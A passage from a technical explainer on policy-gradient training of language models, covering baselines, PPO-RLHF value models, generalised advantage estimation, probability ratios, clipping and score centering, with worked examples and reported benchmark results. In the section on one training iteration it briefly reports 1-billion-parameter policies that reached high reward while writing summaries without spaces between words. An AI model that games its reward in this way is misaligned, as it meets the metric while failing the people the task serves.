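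The derivation also assumes that responses to the same prompt have similar sums of squared scores over their remaining tokens. Under that assumption, the best baseline mixes the weighted average with the plain mean, and near the start of a response it is mostly the plain mean. The method uses only the weighted average, so the Optimal Token Baseline is better treated as a heuristic based on the theory than as the baseline that minimizes variance.

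The gradient estimate is also somewhat biased because each response contributes to its own baseline. Equal weights would only shrink the whole gradient, as described above, but unequal weights shrink some advantages more than others. A response that carries 70% of the weight at some position keeps only 30% of the advantage it would have if its baseline came from the other responses alone. Li and colleagues consider the bias negligible because it falls in proportion to 1/N, but it may be substantial with four responses per prompt.

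The measured gains were nevertheless large. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems directly and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with the help of Python code, using 16 responses per prompt. These were the highest scores each method reached on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, in percent:

| Baseline | Direct, 2024 | Direct, 2025 | With Python, 2024 | With Python, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
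| Average of the other responses | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| One weighted average per response | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

Much of the difference came from stability. Training with most of the other baselines collapsed, often within about 100 steps in the Python setting, with the gradient suddenly growing and accuracy falling. The Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable and performed about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in the direct setting and 68% fewer with Python. When the researchers replaced the probability-based weights with response length, training collapsed early, which supports their doubts about length.

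### Effects of baselines beyond variance

Optimization theory gives a reason to prefer low variance. If L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters move, one update with learning rate α improves the objective on average by at least

(α − Lα²/2) × ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) × Var.

The bound includes a variance penalty that grows with the square of the learning rate. In the two-response example at probability 0.4, the mean baseline makes the learning rate that maximizes the bound about five times as large.

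Baselines with the same variance can lead to very different training, although this bound does not distinguish them. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares pairs of baselines at equal distances above and below b*. Each pair has the same variance because the extra variance depends only on the squared distance from b*.

In the example, baselines of 0 and 4.4 are both 2.2 away from the optimum, and both give a variance of 1.16. A baseline of 0 is below both rewards, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it sampled, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. When the baseline is 4.4, both rewards fall below it and the policy becomes less likely to repeat whatever it sampled. This slows learning but makes it harder for the policy to settle on a bad response. Without a baseline, a reward model's arbitrary zero point can determine which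 of these happens.

Chung and colleagues compared baselines on a problem with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with a probability of less than 1% for the best action and about 88% for the worst. Some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the second-best action when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, but all of them found the best action when it was 0.5 above. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the wrong action, while using the mean reward as the baseline never did. They also proved that there is a three-action problem in which the minimum-variance baseline can fail, while a baseline with higher variance reaches the best policy with certainty.

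The failure happens because the policy generates its own training data. If the minimum-variance baseline is below 0.7, sampling the second-best action makes that action more probable. The policy then samples it more often and the best action less often, until it almost never gets the samples that would correct it.

These results use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter affects the probabilities. When each action has its own logit, the update to a sampled action's logit is proportional to (r − b)/π(a), where r is the reward and b is the baseline. If the action has a probability of 0.001, r − b is therefore multiplied by 1,000. With the ordinary policy gradient, the factor is 1 − π(a), which never exceeds 1.

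*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies the same kind of update and finds that its variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. Subtracting the policy's expected reward still makes the method converge to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. According to the analysis, the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, which keeps the policy from concentrating on one action too early.

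Only part of this work carries over to language models. The equal-variance argument does, because its algebra applies to any policy. Baselines of 0 and 4.4 would also push a language model's samples in opposite directions. The feedback loop carries over too, since PPO-RLHF and ReMax train on the policy's own responses. Chung and colleagues also saw committal and non-committal behavior with the ordinary policy gradient, and differences between equal-variance baselines in tasks with several steps.

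The convergence theorems do not apply directly to PPO-RLHF and ReMax because they rely on the natural policy gradient's very large updates to rare actions, and neither method uses that gradient. For the ordinary gradient, the variance is bounded in the two-action problem, and Chung and colleagues proved a more favorable convergence result. The theorems also concern policies with a few actions and a separate parameter for each, whereas a language model rarely samples the same long response twice, and an update to one response changes the probabilities of many others. The model could still commit too early to a style of answer or a method of solution, but we cannot infer from the theorems how likely this is. A KL penalty limits the risk by keeping the policy near the reference model. Chung and colleagues also prove that sampling every action with a sufficiently large probability is an effective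 remedy, but this is impossible with so many responses.

Li and colleagues attribute the stability of the Optimal Token Baseline to lower variance, but less aggressive updates may also play a part. Because each response contributes to its own baseline, the method shrinks the advantages of the responses with the largest estimated scores, which makes those updates less aggressive. Leaving each response out of its own baseline, as Huang and colleagues do, would help separate the two explanations.

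## How PPO-RLHF estimates advantages with a value model

PPO-RLHF gives every token of a response its own baseline. The baselines come from a value model (also called the critic), a network that takes a partial response as input and predicts how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, the token probably improved the response. Training the value model alongside the policy takes considerable extra compute and memory, and researchers disagree about whether its predictions are good enough to justify that.

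### The four models

PPO-RLHF keeps four networks in memory:

| Model | Function | Changes during this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | No |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |

The policy and the value model need more memory than frozen networks of the same size, because training also stores a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for every parameter. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang (not the Huang of the weighted baseline), Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization experiments with open models and documented more than 20 details of the procedure. For their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, they moved the two frozen models from GPU memory to the computer's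 ordinary memory.

The value model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model with 6 billion parameters each to train policies with up to 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training, which made them worse starting points for a value model. Using a reward model and a value model of that size would also have greatly increased the compute required. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

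A single network can also serve as both policy and value model, as in the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. This saves memory, but Stiennon and colleagues found that separate networks reached clearly higher reward. When the two models share parameters, early updates to the value predictions can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, typically 512. The policy generates one response to each, and the software stores the log-probability of every sampled token.

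Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, dividing the logits by the temperature to make likely tokens even more likely. If they do this only during sampling, the sampling distribution no longer matches the policy being trained. Ziegler and colleagues built the division into the model, so they trained the same distribution that generated the text.

The reward model then scores each complete response. Its network outputs a number at every token, but training on comparisons fits only the one at the end-of-sequence token. For one summary printed by Huang and colleagues, the output is −4.87 after the first token, drops to −7.04 a few tokens later, and ends at 0.65, which is the only valid reward.

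A response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-sequence token therefore has no valid reward. The usual solution is to give it a fixed reward of −1. This also discourages overlong responses, but only if complete responses usually score above −1. Huang and colleagues show a summary from a supervised model that scored −3.4, so it would have received a higher reward if it had reached the length limit without ending.

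Next, the software gives each token a reward equal to the negative of its KL penalty, and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. In the earlier three-token example, with a score of 2 and penalties of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, the token rewards are −0.10, −0.05 and 2.02. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.05 in the main summarization experiments. Developers turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so that the log-probabilities in the penalty are reproducible.

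Some implementations also "whiten" the token rewards. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in a minibatch, this version of whitening replaces each reward r with (r − m)/s + m. Huang and colleagues found that it led to shorter summaries, which the judge model chose less often. One possible reason is that the new reward equals r/s + m(1 − 1/s), so whitening adds the same constant to every token's scaled reward. If m is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the constant is −0.1, and longer responses lose more reward in total.

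The value model then predicts the remaining reward at every position, and PPO converts these predictions into advantages. The policy update weights each token's score by its advantage, with clipping to limit how far repeated updates move the probabilities. The value update moves the predictions towards the rewards that followed. Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. go through each batch four times, while Ouyang et al. go through it once, in eight minibatches of 64.

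The software then discards the responses and samples new ones. InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 responses over 500 iterations, and the replication by Huang and colleagues used a million responses over about 2,000 iterations. The judge model, GPT-3.5, preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the algorithm worked as intended but produced poor policies. These policies achieved higher rewards than the other runs, even with the KL penalty included, but they moved very far from the reference model and wrote summaries without spaces between words. The judge preferred these summaries less than 20% of the time.

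### State values and token advantages

As before, sₜ is the text before the token yₜ. Let rₜ be that token's reward. The state value V(sₜ) is the average total reward from yₜ onwards if the policy completes the response from sₜ. Before the first token, the state value is the expected reward for the prompt, which was 1.8 in the two-response example. After the last token, it is zero.

The advantage of a token compares the outlook after choosing it with the outlook before:

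A(sₜ, yₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Suppose a math problem has a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the policy solves it half the time. A good first step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so that step has an advantage of 0.3. An arithmetic slip then lowers the chance to 0.1, for an advantage of −0.7. The final answer is wrong, for an advantage of −0.1. The advantages sum to −0.5, which is the reward of 0 minus the initial expected reward of 0.5. With a single baseline of 0.5 for the whole response, every token would have a weight of −0.5, including those in the good first step.

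Weighting each token's score by its advantage, rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), gives the correct expected gradient. Given sₜ and yₜ, the expected reward-to-go is rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), so replacing the reward-to-go with this value leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes the noise from all later tokens. Subtracting V(sₜ) also leaves the expected gradient unchanged because V(sₜ) depends only on the text before yₜ.

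The true values are unknown, so PPO-RLHF uses the value model's predictions, written V̂. Substituting them into the formula gives the one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

Lambert calls this estimate the temporal difference residual. It equals the true advantage if the value model's predictions are exact. If they are wrong, the estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### Generalised advantage estimation

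We can rely less on the predictions by using more of the observed rewards. Adding two consecutive one-step errors cancels the prediction between them:

δₜ + δₜ₊₁ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ).

Each additional error we add cancels another prediction. If we add all the errors up to the end of the response, only the observed rewards and the baseline V̂(sₜ) remain.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2015, averages all these estimates. The one-step estimate gets a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on, with the remaining weight on the estimate that runs to the end. The parameter λ is between 0 and 1. The error δₜ appears in every estimate, so its total weight is 1. The next error appears in all but the one-step estimate, so its total weight is λ. Continuing in this way gives

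Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … .

The software computes the advantage estimates from the last token backwards, using Âₜ = δₜ + λÂₜ₊₁. If the discount factor γ were below 1, γλ would replace λ. Lowering λ changes only the estimates, whereas lowering γ would change the objective.

As an example, take a response of three tokens with a final reward of 2 and no KL penalty. The value model predicts 1.0 before the first token, 0.2 before the second and 1.4 before the third. The one-step errors are

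- 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for the first token,
- 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 for the second, and
- 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 for the third.

The advantages depend on λ:

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

When λ is 1, the first token becomes more probable because the final reward of 2 exceeded the initial prediction of 1.0. When λ is 0, it becomes less probable because the prediction fell to 0.2 right after that token. The first token's advantage estimate changes sign at a λ of about 0.53.

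If the true value after the first token was 1.2 rather than the predicted value of 0.2, the correct one-step advantage estimate would have been 0.2, and the prediction error alone made the estimate negative. With λ at 1, the same error doesn't affect the first token's advantage, because the prediction cancels out.

However, the prediction of 0.2 could be right if the first token was a poor choice and a lucky second token rescued the response. In that case, −0.8 would be the better estimate, and λ = 1 would reward the first token for something it did not cause. We cannot tell from a single response which explanation is correct.

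### What λ trades off

Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the error of a prediction. For a given token, the average GAE estimate is the true advantage plus

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) × E[e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The first term does not bias the gradient, because it depends only on the text before the token and so acts as part of the baseline. The second term can bias the gradient, because it depends on which token the policy chose. It is multiplied by 1 − λ, so it disappears at λ = 1. In the example, the prediction after the first token was too low by 1, which lowers that token's advantage by 1 at λ = 0 but by only 0.05 at λ = 0.95.

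A higher λ lets in more noise. If the predictions are exact, the advantages of later tokens average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other. They still add a variance of

λ² Var(Aₜ₊₁) + λ⁴ Var(Aₜ₊₂) + … .

At λ = 1, the estimate includes the full effect of every later choice, and at λ = 0 it includes none. With a perfect value model, λ = 0 would therefore be best. If the value model has large errors, λ close to 1 is better, because the model's predictions then serve only as baselines.

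Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. set λ to 0.95 for summaries of at most about 50 tokens. In a token's advantage estimate, an error 50 tokens later has a weight of 0.08, but an error 200 tokens later has a weight of only 0.00004. In a long response, the final reward therefore affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions.

PPO-RLHF usually whitens the computed advantages by subtracting their mean over the minibatch and dividing by their standard deviation. At λ = 1, if the value model's predictions are all too low by the same amount, the advantages are all too high by that amount, and subtracting the mean removes the excess. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the typical size of the policy updates constant when the scale of the rewards changes.

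### Training the value model

The value model is trained to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the sampled responses. The simplest target, which Lambert uses in his example code, is the reward-to-go, including the KL penalties. The constant prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of the targets, so the model's predictions should approach the average reward-to-go.

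With GAE, the value model's usual training target is Âₜ + V̂(sₜ). In the example, the three targets are all 2.0 at λ = 1, but 0.2, 1.4 and 2.0 at λ = 0. With λ = 0, the prediction before the first token moves towards 0.2, which may itself be wrong. The final reward then affects earlier predictions only as later ones improve over many iterations.

The value model has to learn mostly from single attempts. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 prompts to generate a million responses, so the policy answered each prompt only eight or nine times, and it had changed between those attempts. The value model therefore has to generalize across prompts, and its targets keep changing as the policy improves. Many implementations also limit how much each prediction can change during one iteration. Huang and colleagues set this limit to 0.2 and multiplied the value loss by 0.1 before adding it to the policy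 loss.

Developers usually initialize the value model with a copy of the reward model, which already distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Huang and colleagues say this improves policy gradients early in training and reduces drift from the original model. But the reward model's outputs before the end-of-sequence token were never trained to match any target. In the printed summary, the output falls from −4.99 to −7.04 after the word "for". If these outputs were used as value predictions, the fall would produce a one-step error of about −2 at an ordinary word. The value model has to unlearn such patterns during the first iterations, while the policy is already training on its predictions.

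### The effect of λ in experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, using four values of λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that a pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient estimates are already stable and reducing their variance is not worth the added bias.

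A poor value model could also explain the result. The bias from a low λ is proportional to the value model's errors, so large errors would produce the same ordering even if the variance were high. Measuring the accuracy of the value predictions would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also compares policies by the reward they were trained on, so it shows which λ optimizes that reward best, but not which λ produces the responses people prefer.

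The ablation is evidence against replacing observed rewards with the value model's predictions. It doesn't show whether PPO needs a value model, because even at λ = 1 PPO subtracts V̂(sₜ) from every token's reward-to-go.

### Whether the value model is worth its cost

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) estimates that a value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory and compute needed for optimization. To be worthwhile, the value model should make predictions that are better than a baseline that needs less memory and compute.

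The most direct evidence against the value model comes from *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). Text generation can restart from any partial response, so VinePPO estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling several continuations from that point and averaging their rewards. This needs no value model and has no bias, but it has sampling noise. With nine continuations and a 50% chance of success, for example, the typical error is about 0.17.

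Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well PPO's value models rank alternative next steps from the same partial solution to a mathematics problem, and found that the models did barely better than chance. Replacing the models' predictions with sampled estimates improved results on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. The modified method matched PPO with up to 9 times fewer gradient updates and in up to 3 times less time.

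This result is strong evidence against learned value models, but it supports the idea behind them, because better estimates for partial solutions led to better policies. That conflicts with the view of Ahmadian and colleagues that modeling partial responses is unnecessary. The difference may come from the tasks, since a single wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, while the quality of a chat response may depend less on any one token.

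*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the failures came from how researchers trained the value model. It studies mathematics problems on which models write long chains of reasoning before answering, and identifies two causes of PPO's failure there. The first is initializing the value model from a reward model, whose outputs on unfinished text are misleading. The second is the standard λ of 0.95, with which almost none of the final reward reaches early tokens.

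The proposed method fixes the first problem by training the value model on responses from the unchanged starting policy before reinforcement learning begins. It addresses the second by using λ = 1 to compute the value model's targets and keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The value model learns from observed rewards for responses of any length, and the policy gets less noisy advantage estimates than λ = 1 would give.

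*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a λ that depends on length. For a response of l tokens, it uses λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l) for the policy, which is 0.8 at 100 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the method scored about 60% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Removing individual components gave these scores:

| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
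| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The comparison shows that the value model's usefulness depends heavily on its training. Without pretraining, using the value model was worse than having none, since DAPO, which has no value model, scored 50% from the same starting model. The full method's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for value models in general, because VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the value model, such as an extra loss on correct answers. Yue and colleagues also did not test whether their value model ranks alternative steps better than the value models in *VinePPO* do.

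*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler approach: standard PPO with λ and γ both set to 1, a program to check answers, and no KL penalty. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model as DeepSeek's comparable experiment, it matched or exceeded that experiment's results on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions in about a tenth of the training steps. This agrees with the λ ablation, although on a different kind of task. It also shows that a method can succeed with a value model that supplies only baselines.

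Hu and colleagues report that their value model learned to assign low values to repetitive text. This changes the advantages even at λ = 1. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, but in one response it gets stuck repeating a sentence for 5,000 tokens and receives no reward. With a baseline of 0.5 for the whole response, each of those tokens has an advantage of −0.5. If the value model instead predicts nearly zero once the repetition is established, most of those tokens have an advantage near zero, and the large negative advantages go to the tokens before that point.

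### Tasks with many steps

The case for a value model may be stronger when a language model uses tools over many turns. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training on such tasks with PPO and with GRPO. GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline for every token. It works with few turns but becomes unstable with more, and the reward can suddenly collapse. PPO remains stable but learns more slowly, because the value model needs time to become accurate.

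Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the state value can change during a response. For example, the policy may be likely to find the right answer after a successful web search but unlikely to after a failed one. In a search task, they grouped partial responses that had received identical search results and estimated the value of each group. The gap between these values and the prompt's average could grow large as they allowed more turns.

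A baseline that ignores this gap can be worse than no baseline. Suppose a policy succeeds in half its attempts overall but in only 10% of those that begin with a failed search. After such a search, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, 0.10 with no baseline, and 0.09 with the correct baseline of 0.1. These figures measure the gradient noise only if the length of the score is unrelated to the reward. A value model only needs to be roughly right to help here.

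### Reading values from the policy

The policy's internal states may contain much of the information that a value model has to learn. POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues, replaces the value model with a linear regression that uses these states. Its inputs are averages of the policy's internal activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about the tokens it generated. The policy computes these quantities anyway, so the regression adds almost no computation.

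The regression predicts the expected reward for the prompt, but its inputs include a response. To keep each response's baseline independent of that response, POISE samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one to predict the baseline for the other. The training target is the reward of the response that is not in the input, so the regression learns how difficult the prompt is for the policy instead of whether a particular answer is correct.

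With two responses, the software could use the other response's reward as the baseline, but a single reward is a noisy estimate. If the policy succeeds half the time, the average squared advantage is 0.5 with this baseline, compared with 0.25 with the exact expected reward. A good prediction of the expected reward can eliminate most of this difference.

Choi and colleagues compared the regression with separately trained value models as large as the policy. They used four policies, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The regression predicted the average reward of eight responses about as accurately as the value models, and often more accurately. The comparison somewhat favored the regression because, unlike the value models, it had access to a response and the policy's uncertainty.

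In full training runs on six kinds of automatically checkable problems, POISE outperformed both DAPO and the version that uses the other response's reward, with an equal compute budget. Part of its lead over DAPO may come from training on more prompts, since DAPO sampled eight responses per prompt and so covered a quarter as many prompts with the same number of responses. In a separate test with fixed baselines, Choi and colleagues found that sampling eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than sampling one response for each of eight times as many prompts. This also favors PPO's value model, which needs only one response per prompt.

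POISE gives all the tokens in a response the same baseline, so it cannot do everything a value model does. It predicts that baseline from a different response, which may have gone well where the current one went badly. In the search example, it would still use a baseline near 0.5 after a failed search.

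## How PPO reuses samples with probability ratios and clipping

The policy gradient formula averages over responses from the current policy. Because generating text is slow, PPO reuses each response for several updates, so most updates train on responses from a slightly earlier version of the policy. PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier one. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1.

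### Why samples go stale

InstructGPT made eight updates on each batch, so by the last update the policy had already changed seven times since it generated the responses. Implementations that go through each batch four times use even older samples.

Many systems also generate text and train at the same time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes 50–80% of each training step, and that in reasoning tasks the 99th-percentile response is more than ten times as long as the median. If training waits for the longest responses, most of the hardware sits idle. Asynchronous systems therefore train on finished responses while longer ones are still being generated. DORA finishes each response with the model version that started it and limits how many versions behind the latest that version can be. Its throughput was up to 2.12 times that of synchronous training, and the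 models learned equally well.

Even with identical parameters, the generation and training programs can give different probabilities. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example with 4-bit numbers, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Developers can make the two programs agree more closely, but this makes generation less efficient. Some instead accept a larger mismatch and quantize the model for generation, storing its numbers at lower precision to save time and memory.

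### The correction by probability ratio

Let π_old be the policy that generated the responses and π the current policy. For a single prompt, weight each response by the ratio

ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π_old(y|x).

When we average over responses from π_old, each response appears with probability π_old(y|x), which cancels the denominator:

Σ π_old(y|x) × ρ(y) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x) = ∇J.

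This technique, called importance sampling, requires π_old to give a positive probability to every response that π can produce. For example, if the generation program never samples unlikely tokens, the ratios cannot correct for the missing responses.

In the earlier example, responses A and B have rewards of 3 and 1. Suppose A had probability 0.4 when the policy generated the samples and has probability 0.6 now. The scores are now 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, so the true gradient is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. Without a correction, the old samples give 0.4 × 3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 × (−0.6) = 0.12 on average, a quarter of the true value. The probability ratios are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for A and 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 for B. Weighting the two terms by these ratios gives 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48, which equals the true gradient.

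### Ratios for whole responses and for single tokens

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If every token has a ratio of 1.02, a 200-token response has a ratio of about 52. A few responses can then dominate the gradient estimate.

The effective sample size measures this loss. As a fraction of the batch, it is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. Suppose each token's ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever text precedes it. Its average square is 1.01, so for 200 tokens the average square of their product is 1.01²⁰⁰ = 7.3. The effective sample size is then about 14% of the batch. With 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.005%.

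PPO instead weights each token's score by that token's own ratio,

ρₜ = π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_old(yₜ|sₜ).

These ratios stay much closer to 1, but they correct only for the choice of each token given the text before it. That text and the estimate of what will follow still come from the old policy. The average of ρₜÂₜ over the old samples, where Âₜ is the token's advantage, is therefore a surrogate for the true objective. Its gradient equals the true policy gradient when the two policies are the same, but generally not when they differ.

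For example, suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The old policy picks the right token half the time at each position, so its expected reward is 0.25. If a new policy picks the right token 60% of the time at each position, its expected reward is 0.36. The surrogate estimate is 0.35 because it adds 0.05 for each token but leaves out the additional gain from improving both. At 90%, the estimate is 0.65, but the true value is 0.81.

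Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound this error by

2 × A_max × (Σ εₜ)².

A_max is the largest possible magnitude of an advantage, and εₜ is the largest amount of probability that the two policies distribute differently over the next token at position t. If εₜ is 0.001 everywhere, the bound is 0.02 × A_max for 100 tokens but 2 × A_max for 1,000 tokens. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a policy change harmless for short answers may be too large for long ones.

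Han and Hu point out that, for a small enough update, improving the surrogate only guarantees a better policy than the one that generated the text. If that policy was worse than the current one, for instance because of quantization, the update can still lower the expected reward.

### PPO's clipped objective

Maximizing the surrogate without any limit would change the policy too much. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues therefore maximize the average of

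min(ρₜ × Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âₜ).

The clip function sets any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest bound. When ε is 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which makes the objective a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate.

The effect depends on the sign of the advantage. These are the values for advantages of 1 and −1:

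| Ratio | Advantage 1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2, gradient stops | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3, gradient continues |
| 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7, gradient continues | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8, gradient stops |

If a good token is already 30% more probable than before, the objective no longer changes with its ratio, so it stops pushing the probability up. The gradient still lowers the probability of a bad token that has become 30% more probable, because that token has moved in the wrong direction. A bad token can become more probable because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update to one changes the probabilities of others.

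The ReMax paper and *Proximal Policy Gradient* (2020) put the advantage outside the minimum, as min(ρₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) × Âₜ. For positive advantages, this is the same objective as with the advantage inside. For negative advantages, it reverses which side is clipped. At a ratio of 1.3, the gradient is zero although the bad token has become more probable, and at 0.7, the gradient continues to push the token's probability down.

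In the two-response example, a baseline of 1.8 gives A an advantage of 1.2 and B an advantage of −0.8. A's gradient becomes zero when its probability rises above 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. B's gradient becomes zero when its probability falls below 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, at which point A's probability is 0.52. Repeated small updates on these samples would therefore raise A's probability from 0.40 to about 0.52.

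Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy, but Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, note that it places no hard bound on the size of an update, the KL divergence or the accumulated change. One large step can move a ratio well past 1.2, and updates to other tokens can push it further. Rane and colleagues replaced clipping's abrupt gradient cutoff with a gradient that fades smoothly to zero, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue. With this change, the reward rose from 0.195 to 0.500 when they used a value model, but fell slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457, when they used a group-mean baseline with two responses per prompt. The smooth version also did not consistently reduce how far the policy moved. With three runs per method, these results are weak evidence that the abrupt cutoff causes serious problems.

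A more basic objection is that the probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2, far outside the clipping range, although the probability has changed by only 0.001. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is a change 150 times as large, but its ratio of 1.19 stays inside the range.

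### How limiting the ratio interferes with the baseline

Limiting the ratios generally makes the average gradient depend on the baseline again, because the weighted score no longer averages to zero. Suppose the software keeps the old samples from the example and uses the clipped ratios as weights, 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The average weighted score is

0.4 × 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.096.

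The average update is now 0.288 instead of 0.48. If the reward model scored both responses 5 points higher, the average update would be 0.288 − 5 × 0.096 = −0.192, and training would make the better response less probable.

PPO's gradient also depends on the baseline, although PPO stops the gradient entirely for some tokens instead of weighting it by a clipped ratio. At these probabilities, a baseline of 1.8 stops the gradients of both responses. With no baseline, both advantages are positive, so A's gradient stops while B's continues. The average is then 0.6 × 0.67 × 1 × (−0.6) = −0.24, which again favors the worse response.

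Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change this covariance. In the example with clipped weights, it is 0.288 + 1.8 × 0.096 = 0.461, which still does not exactly equal the true gradient because clipping changed the weights.

They prove that when a method limits the ratio of each whole response, the group-mean baseline estimates this covariance without bias, apart from the constant factor (G − 1)/G. The average weighted score is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the mean reward cancels it.

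When a method limits each token's ratio, the group-mean baseline is generally biased. Each partial response has its own average weighted score, and different responses pass through different partial responses, so subtracting the same mean from every response's reward no longer cancels these averages. This leaves an extra term, the covariance between the reward and the sum of the average weighted scores along the response, which disappears if the ratios are exact.

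### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove the problem by changing the score instead of the reward. If the software samples a token from one distribution and computes its score with another, the average update after a given partial response has two parts:

average reward × average score + covariance of reward and score.

They call the product of the two averages drift. It contains no information about which token led to a higher reward. Drift trains the policy to imitate the model that generated the text when the average reward after baseline subtraction is positive, and pushes the policy away from that model when the average is negative. That model is a slightly distorted copy of the policy and later receives the policy's updated parameters, so the errors can compound.

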